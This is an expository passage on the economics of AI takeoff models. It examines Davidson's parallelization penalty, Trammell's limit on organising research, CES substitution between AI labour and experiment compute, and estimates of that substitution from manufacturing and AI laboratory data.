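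However, a result in *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* is hard to reconcile with a fixed r. When the reviewer lowered λ from 0.7 to 0.1 in the best-guess settings, full automation moved only from 2040 to 2045. A rough calculation with r fixed suggests the delay should have been far longer. With λ at 0.1, software would grow at about 3% a year and FLOP per dollar at about 9%, even if human research effort grew throughout at its full rate after wake up. Between 2022 and 2045, this growth would raise effective compute about 16-fold. More chips, and a larger share of them in one training run, might contribute another factor of a million. Starting from 3e24, the largest run would then reach about 5e31 2020-FLOP, less than the 1e32 needed to automate even 20% of tasks.

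One possible explanation is that the playground raises r automatically when a user lowers λ. If so, the high ranking would reflect real effects, namely the longer lag and the weaker response to sudden automation. It is unconfirmed whether the code makes this adjustment, so it is also unclear how much the ranking overstates the importance of λ.

The effect of λ also depends on the other settings. A reader who repeated the review's experiment found a delay of two years with the aggressive settings and three with their own. The reviewer replied that it was more than five years with the conservative settings. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a separate set of comments on Davidson's report, warns that because of such interactions, changing one parameter while leaving the rest at their defaults can mislead. Its author wanted Davidson to average each parameter's effect over many values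 of the others and to test parameters in pairs. Testing λ and r as a pair would show how much of the effect remains when both change together.

### Crowding and scarce chips

A shortage of experiment compute can look like crowding, where researchers duplicate each other's work, because in both cases additional researchers achieve less than the earlier ones did. More chips relieve the shortage but don't reduce the duplication.

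The summary's software equation shows the two effects separately. Suppose experiments have a share of 0.3 and λ is 0.7. If a laboratory doubles its human and AI labour but gets no more chips for experiments, research input rises 1.62-fold, and the penalty reduces this to a 1.40-fold rise in effective input. If the laboratory also doubles its chips, research input doubles and effective input rises 1.62-fold instead of 1.40-fold. The remaining gap between 1.62 and 2 comes from the penalty, which the laboratory can reduce by finding a better way to organise the work but not by buying more chips.

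In historical data, the penalty for doing research in parallel is easy to confuse with a shortage of compute for experiments. If a field hires people faster than it acquires chips, progress per researcher falls, and an economist who counts only the people might conclude that λ is low. A model that uses this λ and also includes a term for experiment compute would count the shortage twice.

### A limit on how much research a field can organise

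With a constant λ, additional workers always help. If λ is 0.7, each doubling of the workforce adds 62% to effective input, no matter how large the workforce already is. A billionfold increase in workers multiplies effective input by two million. This matters in the Full Takeoff Model because its best-guess run ends with enough compute for ten trillion AI workers.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that this is implausible. He compares research with ordinary production. A firm that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but a second copy of the same discovery is almost worthless. Additional researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

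Trammell's example is engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools would let them do more of this at once. With an accurate simulator of the production line, for example, they could test many changes in parallel.

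Trammell calls such tools and methods parallelization technology. In the simplest version of the idea, a field has a capacity P, the most research input that it can organise at the time, and

usable research input = the smaller of I and P

Trammell thinks P has usually grown fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the tighter limit. Full automation could reverse this, because the number of AI researchers might grow much faster than anyone's ability to organise them.

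The outcome then depends on how fast P grows. If it keeps up with research input, the usual forecasts still hold. If it grows more slowly than research input but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates without limit, but less quickly. If P grows only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

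A constant exponent cannot represent such a limit. Suppose that a laboratory can organise the work of 10,000 researchers and its AI workforce grows from 10,000 to a million. With λ at 0.7, effective input rises 25-fold, but with a fixed P it does not rise at all. Lowering λ would make the model understate progress while the workforce is below the limit, and would still allow unlimited gains beyond it. To represent Trammell's argument, the Full Takeoff Model would need to add P as a quantity that grows through research of its own.

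Past data do not help to estimate this limit, because if researchers were always scarcer than the capacity to organise them, the limit never applied in the past. Trammell concludes that slow progress relative to research input would still be evidence against an explosion, but that fast progress is not enough to establish one.

Unlimited chips would not remove the limit either. Trammell considers running every possible experiment at once and picking the best result, but a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many to store, let alone test. Part of Trammell's limit comes from waiting for experiments, and only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten the wait. Neither λ nor a larger supply of experiment compute accounts for this delay.

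The rest of the limit comes from coordination, where AI might do much better than people. New copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge without years of training, and they can share code and records of experiments. Trammell expects that replacing human researchers with AI could bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

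Trammell also lists benefits of automation that do not depend on the number of researchers. AI systems may become better at choosing which ideas to pursue, and unlike human employees, they will presumably not leave to start rival companies. A limit on parallel work would therefore slow automated research but not remove all its advantages.

Trammell cites Anthropic's agent teams as an example of parallelization technology. They coordinate many AI agents so that a single project can use more compute at once. But the existence of such a system does not show how quickly the benefit of adding agents declines, and Trammell wrote in July 2026 that researchers had barely studied this question.

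Trammell proposes an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work for the same length of time on the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. Researchers could see at what group size additional agents begin mostly repeating others' work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Because all the groups would start from the same state of knowledge, researchers could also use the results to estimate λ independently of r. Each agent would need the same amount of experiment compute in every group, since otherwise larger groups might do worse only because each agent had less compute.

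## How far AI labour can replace compute in the model

A laboratory that gains AI researchers but no chips can still get more out of its experiments, because the new researchers can plan each run more carefully and catch bugs that would have wasted it. In the Full Takeoff Model, how far this work makes up for the lack of additional chips depends mainly on the substitution parameter ρ (rho) in the CES functions that combine the inputs to research.

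### The CES function

Let G be the total cognitive labour in a field, from people and AI together, and X the experiment compute. Both are relative to their starting amounts, so each begins at 1. If experiments have a share α of the research, the CES function is

I = (α × X^ρ + (1−α) × G^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The formula is a kind of weighted average. It raises each input to the power ρ, averages the results with weights α and 1−α, and raises that average to the power 1/ρ.

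When ρ is 1, the result is an ordinary average, and a laboratory could stop its experiments and make up the loss entirely with more labour. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, X^α × G^(1−α), which is the form of the simplified equations for software and hardware research. When ρ is below 0, a shortage of one input limits the result no matter how much there is of the other. This limit tightens as ρ falls, and in the extreme case only the scarcer input counts.

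Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1−ρ), instead of ρ. It describes how a laboratory that wants the most research for its money responds to prices. Suppose the price of AI labour halves and the price of chips stays the same. With an elasticity of 1 (ρ = 0), the laboratory doubles its ratio of labour to chips and divides its budget as before. With an elasticity of 0.5 (ρ = −1), it raises the ratio by only 41%, and chips take a larger share of the budget.

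The following table shows how many times research input rises when cognitive labour grows and experiment compute does not, with α at 0.3.

| Increase in cognitive labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.25 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 100 times | 25 | 14 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times | 126 | 31 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| 1 million times | 16,000 | 93 | 11 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 123 | 11 | 3.3 |

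The highest and lowest results differ by less than a factor of two for a tenfold increase in labour, but by a factor of nearly 5,000 for a millionfold increase. The value of ρ therefore matters far more for a huge AI workforce than for any change in laboratory staffing before 2023, so ρ is hard to estimate from those past changes.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Scarce chips and the cognitive tasks that AI cannot yet do are separate bottlenecks, though they are easy to confuse. As long as people have to do those tasks, a shortage of people holds back research even in a laboratory with plenty of chips. The shortage of people ends once AI can do every cognitive task, but research still requires experiments.

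The model uses a CES function for the cognitive tasks too. Suppose a field has many equally important tasks and people do an equal amount of work on each. Call that amount 1, so that G is also 1. AI then automates a fraction x of the tasks, and everyone who did them moves to the rest. Each remaining task now gets 1/(1−x) times as much work as before. If AI does the same amount on each of its own tasks, G rises to

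minimum G = 1/(1−x)

The most that AI could add comes from an unlimited number of AI workers. When ρ is negative, a huge number raised to the power ρ is close to zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the average. Only the human tasks are left:

maximum G = ((1−x) × (1/(1−x))^ρ)^(1/ρ) = (1/(1−x))^(1+1/|ρ|)

where |ρ| is ρ without its minus sign. A footnote in the summary on Coefficient Giving's website gives these two bounds, along with Davidson's best guess of −0.5 for ρ. The exponent is then 3, which gives a maximum of 8 times when AI automates half of the tasks. With ρ at −0.25 the maximum would be 32 times, and with ρ at −1 it would be 4.

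Most of this gain comes from the first additions of AI labour. If AI has automated half of the tasks and supplies ten times as much labour as people do, G rises 4.6-fold with ρ at −0.5. It rises 6.6-fold with a hundred times as much labour and 7.5-fold with a thousand times as much. The Cobb–Douglas form would give a 63-fold rise in that last case.

Additional AI workers add so little because they can do only tasks that are no longer scarce. Once AI supplies 100 times as much labour as people do, doubling the AI workforce again raises G by less than 6%, compared with 41% in the Cobb–Douglas form. This resembles the Baumol effect in economics. When productivity soars in one part of the economy, its products become cheap, and the parts that have not improved account for more of the total cost. If AI increased the amount of therapy a hundredfold, for example, the price of therapy would fall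 and the value of the industry would rise by much less.

*Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* gives the Baumol effect as one reason to expect smaller gains from automation than Davidson does. But a CES function with a negative ρ already includes this effect, so lowering the gains further to account for it would count it twice.

The same review has a better objection to the minimum of 1/(1−x). Firms may replace people with AI that does the job less well if it is cheap enough. In the review's example, a trader on a salary of $100,000 brings in $150,000 a year, and an algorithm with no salary brings in $140,000. The bank should choose the algorithm, even though the bank's output falls. Davidson's model avoids this case by assuming that AI takes over a task only when it can produce enough to make it worthwhile for everyone to leave that task. Firms can often reach that level with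 a cheap system by running more copies of it. That works for routine email, but probably less well for research tasks in which many mediocre ideas can't replace a good one.

The review suggests that a 1.5-fold gain might be more realistic than a twofold gain when AI automates half of all work. In the model, this would happen if AI supplied only half as much labour as people do. Some people would then keep doing tasks that AI can perform, because there would be too few AI workers to cover them.

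The unautomated tasks also delay the point at which AI contributes more than hiring to growth in research input. In the Cobb–Douglas form, AI adds f × g(C) to the yearly growth of software research input, where f is the fraction of tasks automated and g(C) is the growth rate of the effective compute that runs AI workers. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson assumed that this compute grows about 100% a year, so AI's contribution would overtake the 25% growth from hiring once AI had automated a quarter of the tasks. The threshold for hardware is almost the same. Equipment has a 30% weight there, so AI adds only 0.7 × f × 100%, but it has to overtake just 17% growth in human effort. Davidson recognised that the CES version would require more automation, and guessed that about 35% was more realistic for software.

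### The ceiling from experiments and equipment

Once AI can do all the cognitive work, G can grow as fast as developers can add AI workers. If experiment compute stays fixed, research input still has an upper limit. As G becomes very large, G^ρ shrinks towards zero, and only the experiments are left in the formula:

maximum I = (α × X^ρ)^(1/ρ) = α^(1/ρ) × X

Since X starts at 1, unlimited labour can multiply research input by at most α^(1/ρ). With α at 0.3, this ceiling is about 123 if ρ is −0.25, 11 if ρ is −0.5 and 3.3 if ρ is −1. The ceiling hardly limits research when ρ is closer to zero. At −0.1, it is about 170,000.

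To interpret ρ = −1, suppose each research project spends 30% of its time waiting for experiments and 70% on thinking and programming. If AI reduces the thinking and programming time to zero, the project still takes 30% as long as before, so research goes 3.3 times as fast. A higher ρ implies that additional labour can also reduce the need for experiments, for example by getting more information from each run. A value of −0.25 implies that additional labour could produce up to 123 times as much research from the same amount of computation.

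A higher ceiling also takes more labour to approach. To bring research input to half its maximum, labour has to rise 2.3-fold with ρ at −1, 32-fold with ρ at −0.5, and about 23,000-fold with ρ at −0.25. In the last case the ceiling is 123 times the original research input, but a laboratory with 100 times as much cognitive labour would get only 14 times as much.

As labour becomes plentiful, experiments limit progress more. At the start, 1% more chips adds about 0.3% to research input. After a thousandfold increase in labour, 1% more chips adds 0.7% if ρ is −0.25 and 0.9% if ρ is −0.5. The share α therefore measures this effect only at the starting point in a CES function, whereas in the Cobb–Douglas form the effect never changes.

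The most research a laboratory can do with unlimited labour rises in proportion to its experiment compute, so doubling its chips for experiments doubles this ceiling. In hardware research, K (the amount of equipment) takes the place of X, and the ceiling rises in proportion to K.

The ceiling also depends heavily on α, the equipment share. Davidson's value of 0.3 comes from data on research costs rather than from capital's share of national income, according to a footnote in *Takeoff speeds report*. The data cover research in general, not just hardware. Labour makes up 65% of the costs, or as much as 90% if it includes certain disputed categories, which leaves between 10% and 35% for equipment. With ρ at −0.25, an equipment share of 35% gives a ceiling of 67, and a share of 10% gives a ceiling of 10,000.

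Some research tasks require physical work, such as moving silicon wafers between machines. Davidson suggested counting this work as part of the equipment, because AI without a body cannot do it. A field with many such tasks has a larger α and a lower ceiling.

The two bottlenecks can apply at once. The table below shows the most that unlimited AI workers could achieve if the model first combines human and AI labour, with ρ at −0.5, and then combines the total with a fixed amount of equipment or experiment compute, which has a share of 0.3.

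| Cognitive tasks automated | Largest gain in cognitive labour | Largest gain in research, equipment ρ = −0.25 | Largest gain in research, equipment ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 8 times | 3.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 75% | 64 times | 11 times | 6.7 times |
| 90% | 1,000 times | 31 times | 9.6 times |
| 99% | 1 million times | 93 times | 11 times |
| 100% | unlimited | 123 times | 11 times |

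Until AI has automated about half of the tasks, the shortage of people limits research so much that it hardly matters how easily labour can replace equipment. Lowering ρ, the parameter that sets this substitutability, from −0.25 to −0.5 reduces research input by only 12% at 50% automation, but by 91% at full automation. A shortage of experiment compute would therefore be most noticeable late in takeoff and afterwards.

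### Davidson's guesses

Davidson guessed the ceilings directly, at about 100 times for hardware research and six times for GDP. He called the evidence he had considered "weakly-relevant".

Davidson set the limit for research much higher than the limit for the economy because of a thought experiment. He imagined copying the smartest human minds onto computers and running billions of them at 100 times normal speed. He thought they could speed up research and development a great deal, but would soon run short of physical infrastructure if they tried to provide people with more goods and services using existing technology.

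This is a good reason to expect a higher ceiling for research than for GDP, but it does not show how high either should be. Ceilings of 20 or 1,000 for hardware research would fit the thought experiment as well as 100. The billions of fast minds would also have to wait while factories made their test chips, and the dispute is over how much they could shorten that wait by choosing their tests cleverly.

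For a given equipment share α, each ceiling implies a value of ρ equal to the logarithm of α divided by the logarithm of the ceiling.

| Quantity | Equipment share (α) | Davidson's ceiling | Implied ρ | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | 0.3 | about 100 times | −0.26 | 0.79 |
| GDP, in the summary | 0.5 | about 6 times | −0.39 | 0.72 |
| GDP, in the full report | 0.5 | about 4 times | −0.5 | 0.67 |

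Round values of ρ, such as −0.25 for hardware research and −0.4 for GDP, would give ceilings of 123 and 5.7, close to the guesses in the summary. The playground's actual defaults are unconfirmed. A single ρ of −0.5 cannot produce all of Davidson's figures, because with an equipment share of 0.3 it would limit hardware research to an 11-fold gain. The model probably has separate values of ρ for unautomated tasks and for equipment. The summary's ranking of influential parameters also supports this, because one of the parameters describes only how much unautomated cognitive tasks hold back research.

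A ρ of −0.5 and an equipment share of 0.5 give exactly the lower GDP ceiling in the full report. Davidson may have started with −0.5 for GDP and later moved it closer to zero. That would fit the other signs that the full report contains passages from an older version of the model.

The equipment share for GDP is uncertain. Workers receive about half of world output, and Davidson treated all of this as payment for cognitive labour, although some of it pays for physical work. He acknowledged that this overstates the role of cognitive labour in the world economy, but he cared more about the semiconductor industry, where he thought the figure fit better. If equipment and physical work had a share of 0.6 instead of 0.5, GDP could grow at most 3.7-fold with a ρ of −0.39.

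Davidson's value for hardware research is within the range of a later estimate for research in the United States. Growiec, McAdam and Muck (2023) found an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 between research equipment and research labour, or a ρ between −0.43 and −0.25. Even this narrow range allows ceilings from 17 to 123 if α is 0.3. Davidson's later essay for the research group Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argues that labour can probably replace compute in AI research more easily than estimates from other fields suggest.

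The summary gives no ceiling for software research, which is where experiment compute matters. One line in *Takeoff speeds report* assigns a constant fraction of research tasks to physical compute, measured in FLOP rather than 2020-FLOP. The line refers to hardware research, but "hardware" may be a slip for "software", because the line follows a full description of how equipment limits hardware research and introduces physical compute as a "similar dynamic". If so, Part 1 of the full report mentions the bottleneck that other passages there leave out. But the line gives neither α nor ρ, so the figure of 100 for hardware is at best a loose guide to how far AI labour could speed up software research without more chips.

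### How the parallelization penalty lowers the ceiling

The ceiling of 123 applies to the output of the CES function before the parallelization penalty, an exponent λ that accounts for researchers getting in one another's way. The penalty can lower the ceiling a great deal, depending on where in the calculation the exponent is applied.

According to the playground's description, the exponent λ applies to the whole output of the CES function. With λ at 0.7, unlimited labour can then raise the effective input to at most 123^0.7, or about 29, times its original level.

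Applying the exponent to labour and experiments separately, before the CES function combines them, would instead leave the ceiling at 123. Experiment compute stays at 1, and 1^0.7 is still 1, while unlimited labour raised to the power 0.7 is still unlimited. The penalty would only increase the labour needed to approach the ceiling.

| ρ | Ceiling without a penalty | Penalty on the whole output | Penalty on each input |
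|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 123 times | 29 times | 123 times |
| −0.5 | 11 times | 5.4 times | 11 times |
| −1 | 3.3 times | 2.3 times | 3.3 times |

Where the penalty is applied matters less when the workforce is limited. If labour rises a thousandfold and ρ is −0.25, effective input rises 11-fold with the penalty on the whole output and 15-fold with the penalty on each input. When labour and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the two methods give identical results. For example, doubling both raises effective input 1.62-fold. Data from a period of such growth therefore cannot be used to tell which method is right.

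Neither method is obviously correct. If the penalty represents people duplicating one another's experiments, the duplication wastes chips as well as labour, so it makes sense to reduce the whole output. But unlimited labour with fixed chips cannot lead to more duplicated experiments, because there is no extra compute to run them on. The CES function then already limits what additional researchers can do, and a penalty on the whole output reduces the gain a second time.

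The description of λ makes the intended method clear, but it is unconfirmed whether the released code follows it. If it does, the penalty also narrows the range for partial automation. Automating half of the tasks multiplies research input by 2 to 8 when equipment is not a limit, but multiplies effective input by 1.6 to 4.3 after the penalty.

It is also unclear whether Davidson's guess of 100 for hardware research includes the penalty. The summary describes the ceiling as a limit on the research "work done per year", which fits the output of the CES function. If the guess is a limit on that output, the penalty reduces the maximum speed-up from 100 to 25. But the guess refers to hardware "progress", which the model calculates only after applying the penalty. To speed up progress 100-fold despite the penalty, unlimited labour would have to raise the CES output about 720-fold, and ρ would have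 to be about −0.18 instead of −0.26.

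## Evidence on substitution between researchers and compute

Davidson's 2023 settings for ρ came from guesses about how much unlimited labour could speed up research. Researchers have since looked for data, first from factories and then from AI laboratories. They usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ. This makes ρ negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1. When ρ is positive, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

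### Estimates from manufacturing

Oberfield and Raval (2014), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimated how easily American manufacturers replace labour with capital. They used data on individual plants to combine two effects of higher wages. Each plant uses more machinery, and production moves to plants that already need few workers. For manufacturing as a whole, they found an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7, or a ρ of −0.43, which had been stable since 1970.

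Researchers at Epoch applied this figure to AI because they knew of no good estimate for AI research itself. They concluded that a software-only singularity would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold, in a passage that Davidson quotes in his essay for Forethought. Davidson was not sure how they reached that number. He tried to reconstruct it by rounding ρ to −0.4 and giving compute and labour equal weight, which limits the speed-up from unlimited labour to about six times. If compute has a weight of 0.3 instead, the limit is 20 times.

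The estimate for manufacturing has also changed. In the published version, Oberfield and Raval (2021) put the elasticity at 0.5 to 0.7 (ρ between −1 and −0.43), with a slight decline since 1970. Raval (2018), in *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology*, found only 0.3 to 0.5 within individual plants (ρ between −2.3 and −1). A whole sector can adapt more than a single plant because production can move between plants. AI research may have similar flexibility, since a laboratory that is short of chips can move people to problems that need fewer experiments.

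Estimates from factories are an imperfect guide to research, because a researcher can often redesign an experiment so that a smaller one answers the same question, and factory work offers few comparable savings. The estimate by Growiec and colleagues for American research, 0.7 to 0.8, is a closer comparison, although it covers research of every kind. All these estimates also come from modest changes in the ratio of labour to capital. According to Davidson, that ratio often varies only about twofold in such studies, whereas automation could raise the ratio of labour to compute by many orders of magnitude.

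### Four AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this substitution from AI laboratory data. The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, with one observation per laboratory per year. The regressions use 27 observations, although the stated years add up to 25.

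The method infers σ from how strongly laboratories shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to wages:

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

Whitfill and Wu had to piece together most of these quantities:

| Quantity | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database | Includes operations and product staff |
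| Training compute | Epoch's estimates for notable models, added up by year | Years without a major model repeat the previous year's figure |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | The ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024 |
| Wages | Financial statements, job postings and salary websites | Reliable statements cover only DeepMind and OpenAI's early years |
| Price of compute | Cloud rental prices for graphics processors, per FLOP | Involves guesses about which chips each laboratory used |

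They estimated σ in two ways. The baseline uses total research compute, as in the equation above. The alternative measures compute by the number of frontier experiments it can pay for, meaning experiments as large as the laboratory's training runs. This number is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant that allows for lessons from smaller experiments. The regression then becomes

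ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + (1−σ) × ln(training compute)

The two versions produce opposite results. In the table, the figure after ± is one standard error. The standard errors in every row except the last come from simulations that allow for uncertainty in the data.

| Data or method | σ, total research compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
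| Main estimate | 2.58 ± 0.66 | −0.10 ± 0.42 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 ± 0.63 | −0.77 ± 0.57 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 ± 0.45 | −0.13 ± 0.42 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 ± 0.81 | −0.01 ± 0.42 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 ± 0.12 | −0.13 ± 0.16 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 ± 0.31 | 0.13 ± 0.38 |

The main baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution corresponds to a ρ of 0.61, which implies that labour could replace compute without limit. The frontier estimate of the elasticity is negative, which is impossible in the theory, but it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

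Both results are less certain than they look. Whitfill and Wu write that compute and labour are substitutes in every check of the baseline, but calculating compute prices differently gives an elasticity of 0.89, which is below 1 and makes them weak complements (ρ = −0.12). The estimate from 2020 onwards is also less than one standard error from 1. In the frontier version, two standard errors above the main estimate is 0.74, so that result is compatible with the figure of 0.7 from manufacturing.

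### Why the two estimates conflict

The same history can support both answers. Suppose a laboratory's wages stay constant while the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth. Its staff grows tenfold, and its research compute and largest training run both grow a thousandfold. Research compute per employee has then risen 100-fold after a tenfold change in relative prices, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.

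However, a frontier experiment now uses a thousand times as many FLOP, and each FLOP costs a tenth as much, so the experiment costs 100 times as much. The laboratory can afford the same number of these experiments as before but has ten times the staff, so experiments per employee have fallen to a tenth. That fall, after a 100-fold rise in the price of an experiment, gives a σ of 0.5. The same purchases imply a ρ of 0.5 in the first case and −1 in the second.

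Which version is right depends on whether researchers have to test ideas near the scale of the largest models, and Whitfill and Wu do not settle this. They consider the data for the baseline somewhat better, but point out that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ.

The frontier regression is weaker evidence than it seems, because research compute was calculated as a fixed fraction of training compute, which puts training compute on both sides of the regression. If each laboratory's staff had stayed constant, the regression would have given an elasticity of substitution of exactly zero, whatever the true value. This overlap probably accounts for some of the near-zero estimates and for the regression's very close fit to the data.

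Whitfill and Wu's assumption that experiments use a fixed fraction of compute is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. That is a ratio of nine to one, while Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three. If their ratio was off by the same factor every year, σ would not change, because the error would only shift the constant in the regression. But if the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates of σ could be wrong, and the frontier estimate could be badly wrong.

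Whitfill and Wu list further problems. Their data cover only four firms and a limited number of years, and the growth of training runs explains much of the variation. Some other change, such as researchers becoming more productive, could have raised both wages and compute use. The method also treats all labour as equally skilled and assumes a CES function is the right form.

### Davidson's later range

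In his 2025 essay for Forethought, Davidson put ρ for AI research most likely between −0.2 and 0. He argued that most economic estimates cover short periods, but that over longer periods firms find ways to use a plentiful input, and fast AI workers might do so within days or weeks. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. He cited a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Better algorithms can reduce the compute that experiments need, and some improvements to AI need few large experiments at all. He also found it implausible that unlimited superhuman labour would speed up software progress less than tenfold, which excludes a ρ below −0.3 if compute and labour have equal weight.

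This looks like a change from his 2023 setting for hardware research, where a ceiling of 100 and an equipment share of 0.3 imply a ρ of −0.26, but most of the difference comes from the weights. With the equal weights of the 2025 essay, a ceiling of 100 implies a ρ of −0.15, which is within his new range. His 2023 value for software, if the model had one, is unconfirmed.

The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were more cautious. They expected experiments to be a bottleneck and thought abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster. If these figures are the maximum speed-up from unlimited labour, then with equal weights, a maximum of 2 implies a ρ of −1 and a maximum of 20 implies −0.23. Their scenario did not involve unlimited labour, though, so the maximums they had in mind may have been higher.

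### The objection from history

A CES function with a clearly negative ρ fits the past badly. By one rough estimate, compute for AI experiments grew about 100 million times in the 13 years after AlexNet, while the number of people doing leading AI research grew perhaps 3,000 times, so compute per researcher rose about 30,000 times. If the two inputs were poor substitutes, labour should by now be so scarce relative to compute that more chips would hardly help.

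Suppose compute and labour began with equal shares of research spending, and compute per researcher then rose 30,000-fold. A laboratory that spends efficiently would then give compute 26% of its budget if ρ is −0.1, 11% if ρ is −0.2, and 2% if ρ is −0.4. Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that leading laboratories actually spend 59% to 75% on compute.

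Falling chip prices give laboratories a reason to buy more compute, but prices have not fallen enough for the function to explain a 30,000-fold rise in compute per researcher. With an elasticity of 0.7, that rise would require compute to become about three million times cheaper relative to wages. Davidson found that FLOP per dollar for graphics processors grew at a continuous rate of 28% a year, which makes compute only about 38 times cheaper after 13 years.

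Another defence is that effective labour has grown faster than headcount because researchers have become more productive. But for the shares to stay equal, each researcher would have to be 30,000 times as productive as in 2012, which better programming tools cannot plausibly explain.

Measuring compute by the number of frontier experiments it can run is a better defence. Training runs have grown so quickly that laboratories can probably run no more of these experiments than a decade ago. If that number stayed constant while effective labour grew tenfold, after adjusting for crowding and less able recruits, experiments' share of spending would rise from 50% to 72% with ρ at −0.4. That is close to the actual share in laboratories. Davidson accepted that history counts against the simple version of the CES function but thought the objection was weaker against this one.

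These assumptions are hard to reconcile with the speed of progress, though. They imply that research input grew only about 2.5-fold in a decade, or 9% a year, while Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Each doubling of research input would then have to produce about 12 doublings of efficiency. Davidson estimates 1.25, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate about one. Davidson similarly argued in his essay that if frontier experiments were a true bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed as they became scarcer.

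Critics also use thought experiments, such as one about a laboratory with OpenAI's chips but with researchers who think ten times more slowly. It would presumably make much slower progress, and it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of faster thinking ended at exactly the human level. Davidson replied that laboratories currently pay high salaries for talent and their researchers ask for more chips, so neither input can yet be a complete bottleneck. But this concerns the value of a little more labour today, not the effect of a thousandfold increase.

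### Alternatives to the CES function

A forum post that models automated research at constant compute abandons the CES function for one that follows the stock of ideas over time. With A for the efficiency of algorithms, X for experiment compute and L for labour, its approach amounts to

yearly progress = c × A^p × (A^a × X)^u × (A^b × L)^v

Here c is a constant, and p describes how past discoveries affect the difficulty of new ones. The exponents a and b describe how strongly better algorithms improve the use of experiment compute and the productivity of AI workers, respectively. The weights of the two inputs are u and v. If the chips for experiments and for AI workers stay fixed, yearly progress is proportional to A^(p + a×u + b×v), and percentage growth speeds up if this exponent exceeds 1. For example, if p is 0, u is 0.3, v is 0.5, and a and b are both 1, the exponent is 0.8 and percentage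 growth slows down. If b is 1.5 instead, the exponent is 1.05 and percentage growth speeds up.

This model's predictions differ in two ways from those of a CES function with a negative ρ and fixed physical compute. First, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies progress by 100^v, or ten in the example, and further increases never reach a ceiling. Second, the same chips support more research each time algorithms improve. A CES function could also give the second result if A^a × X replaced X, because the ceiling would then rise with A. The first result follows from multiplying the inputs together, which is the same as setting ρ to 0, so the model assumes easy substitution and provides no evidence for it.

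Ho and Whitfill describe a proposal by Trammell to combine research input with the current level of software in a CES function. In this model, a sudden influx of AI researchers cannot produce an immediate leap, but the limit on their contribution rises as software improves. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which Whitfill co-wrote, leaves out labour and makes algorithmic progress depend only on experiment compute and past progress. The paper justifies this on the grounds that compute may be the main bottleneck and that leaving out labour simplifies the mathematics.

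Ho and Whitfill also consider the Cobb–Douglas case, where ρ is 0, with compute having a two-thirds share of research. Ten times the labour then speeds up research 2.2-fold, compared with fivefold if compute's share is 0.3. The share matters even more when ρ is negative, so an estimate of ρ is of little use without an estimate of the share. At a ρ of −0.2, unlimited labour could speed up research about 410-fold with a compute share of 0.3, 32-fold with equal shares, and 7.6-fold with a compute share of two thirds.

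### Measurements from 2026

In a paper written by September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive. They argue that nobody knows what function combines human researchers, AI and experiment compute, because that depends on how much greater intelligence helps research. They propose that laboratories assign teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI instead of human labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

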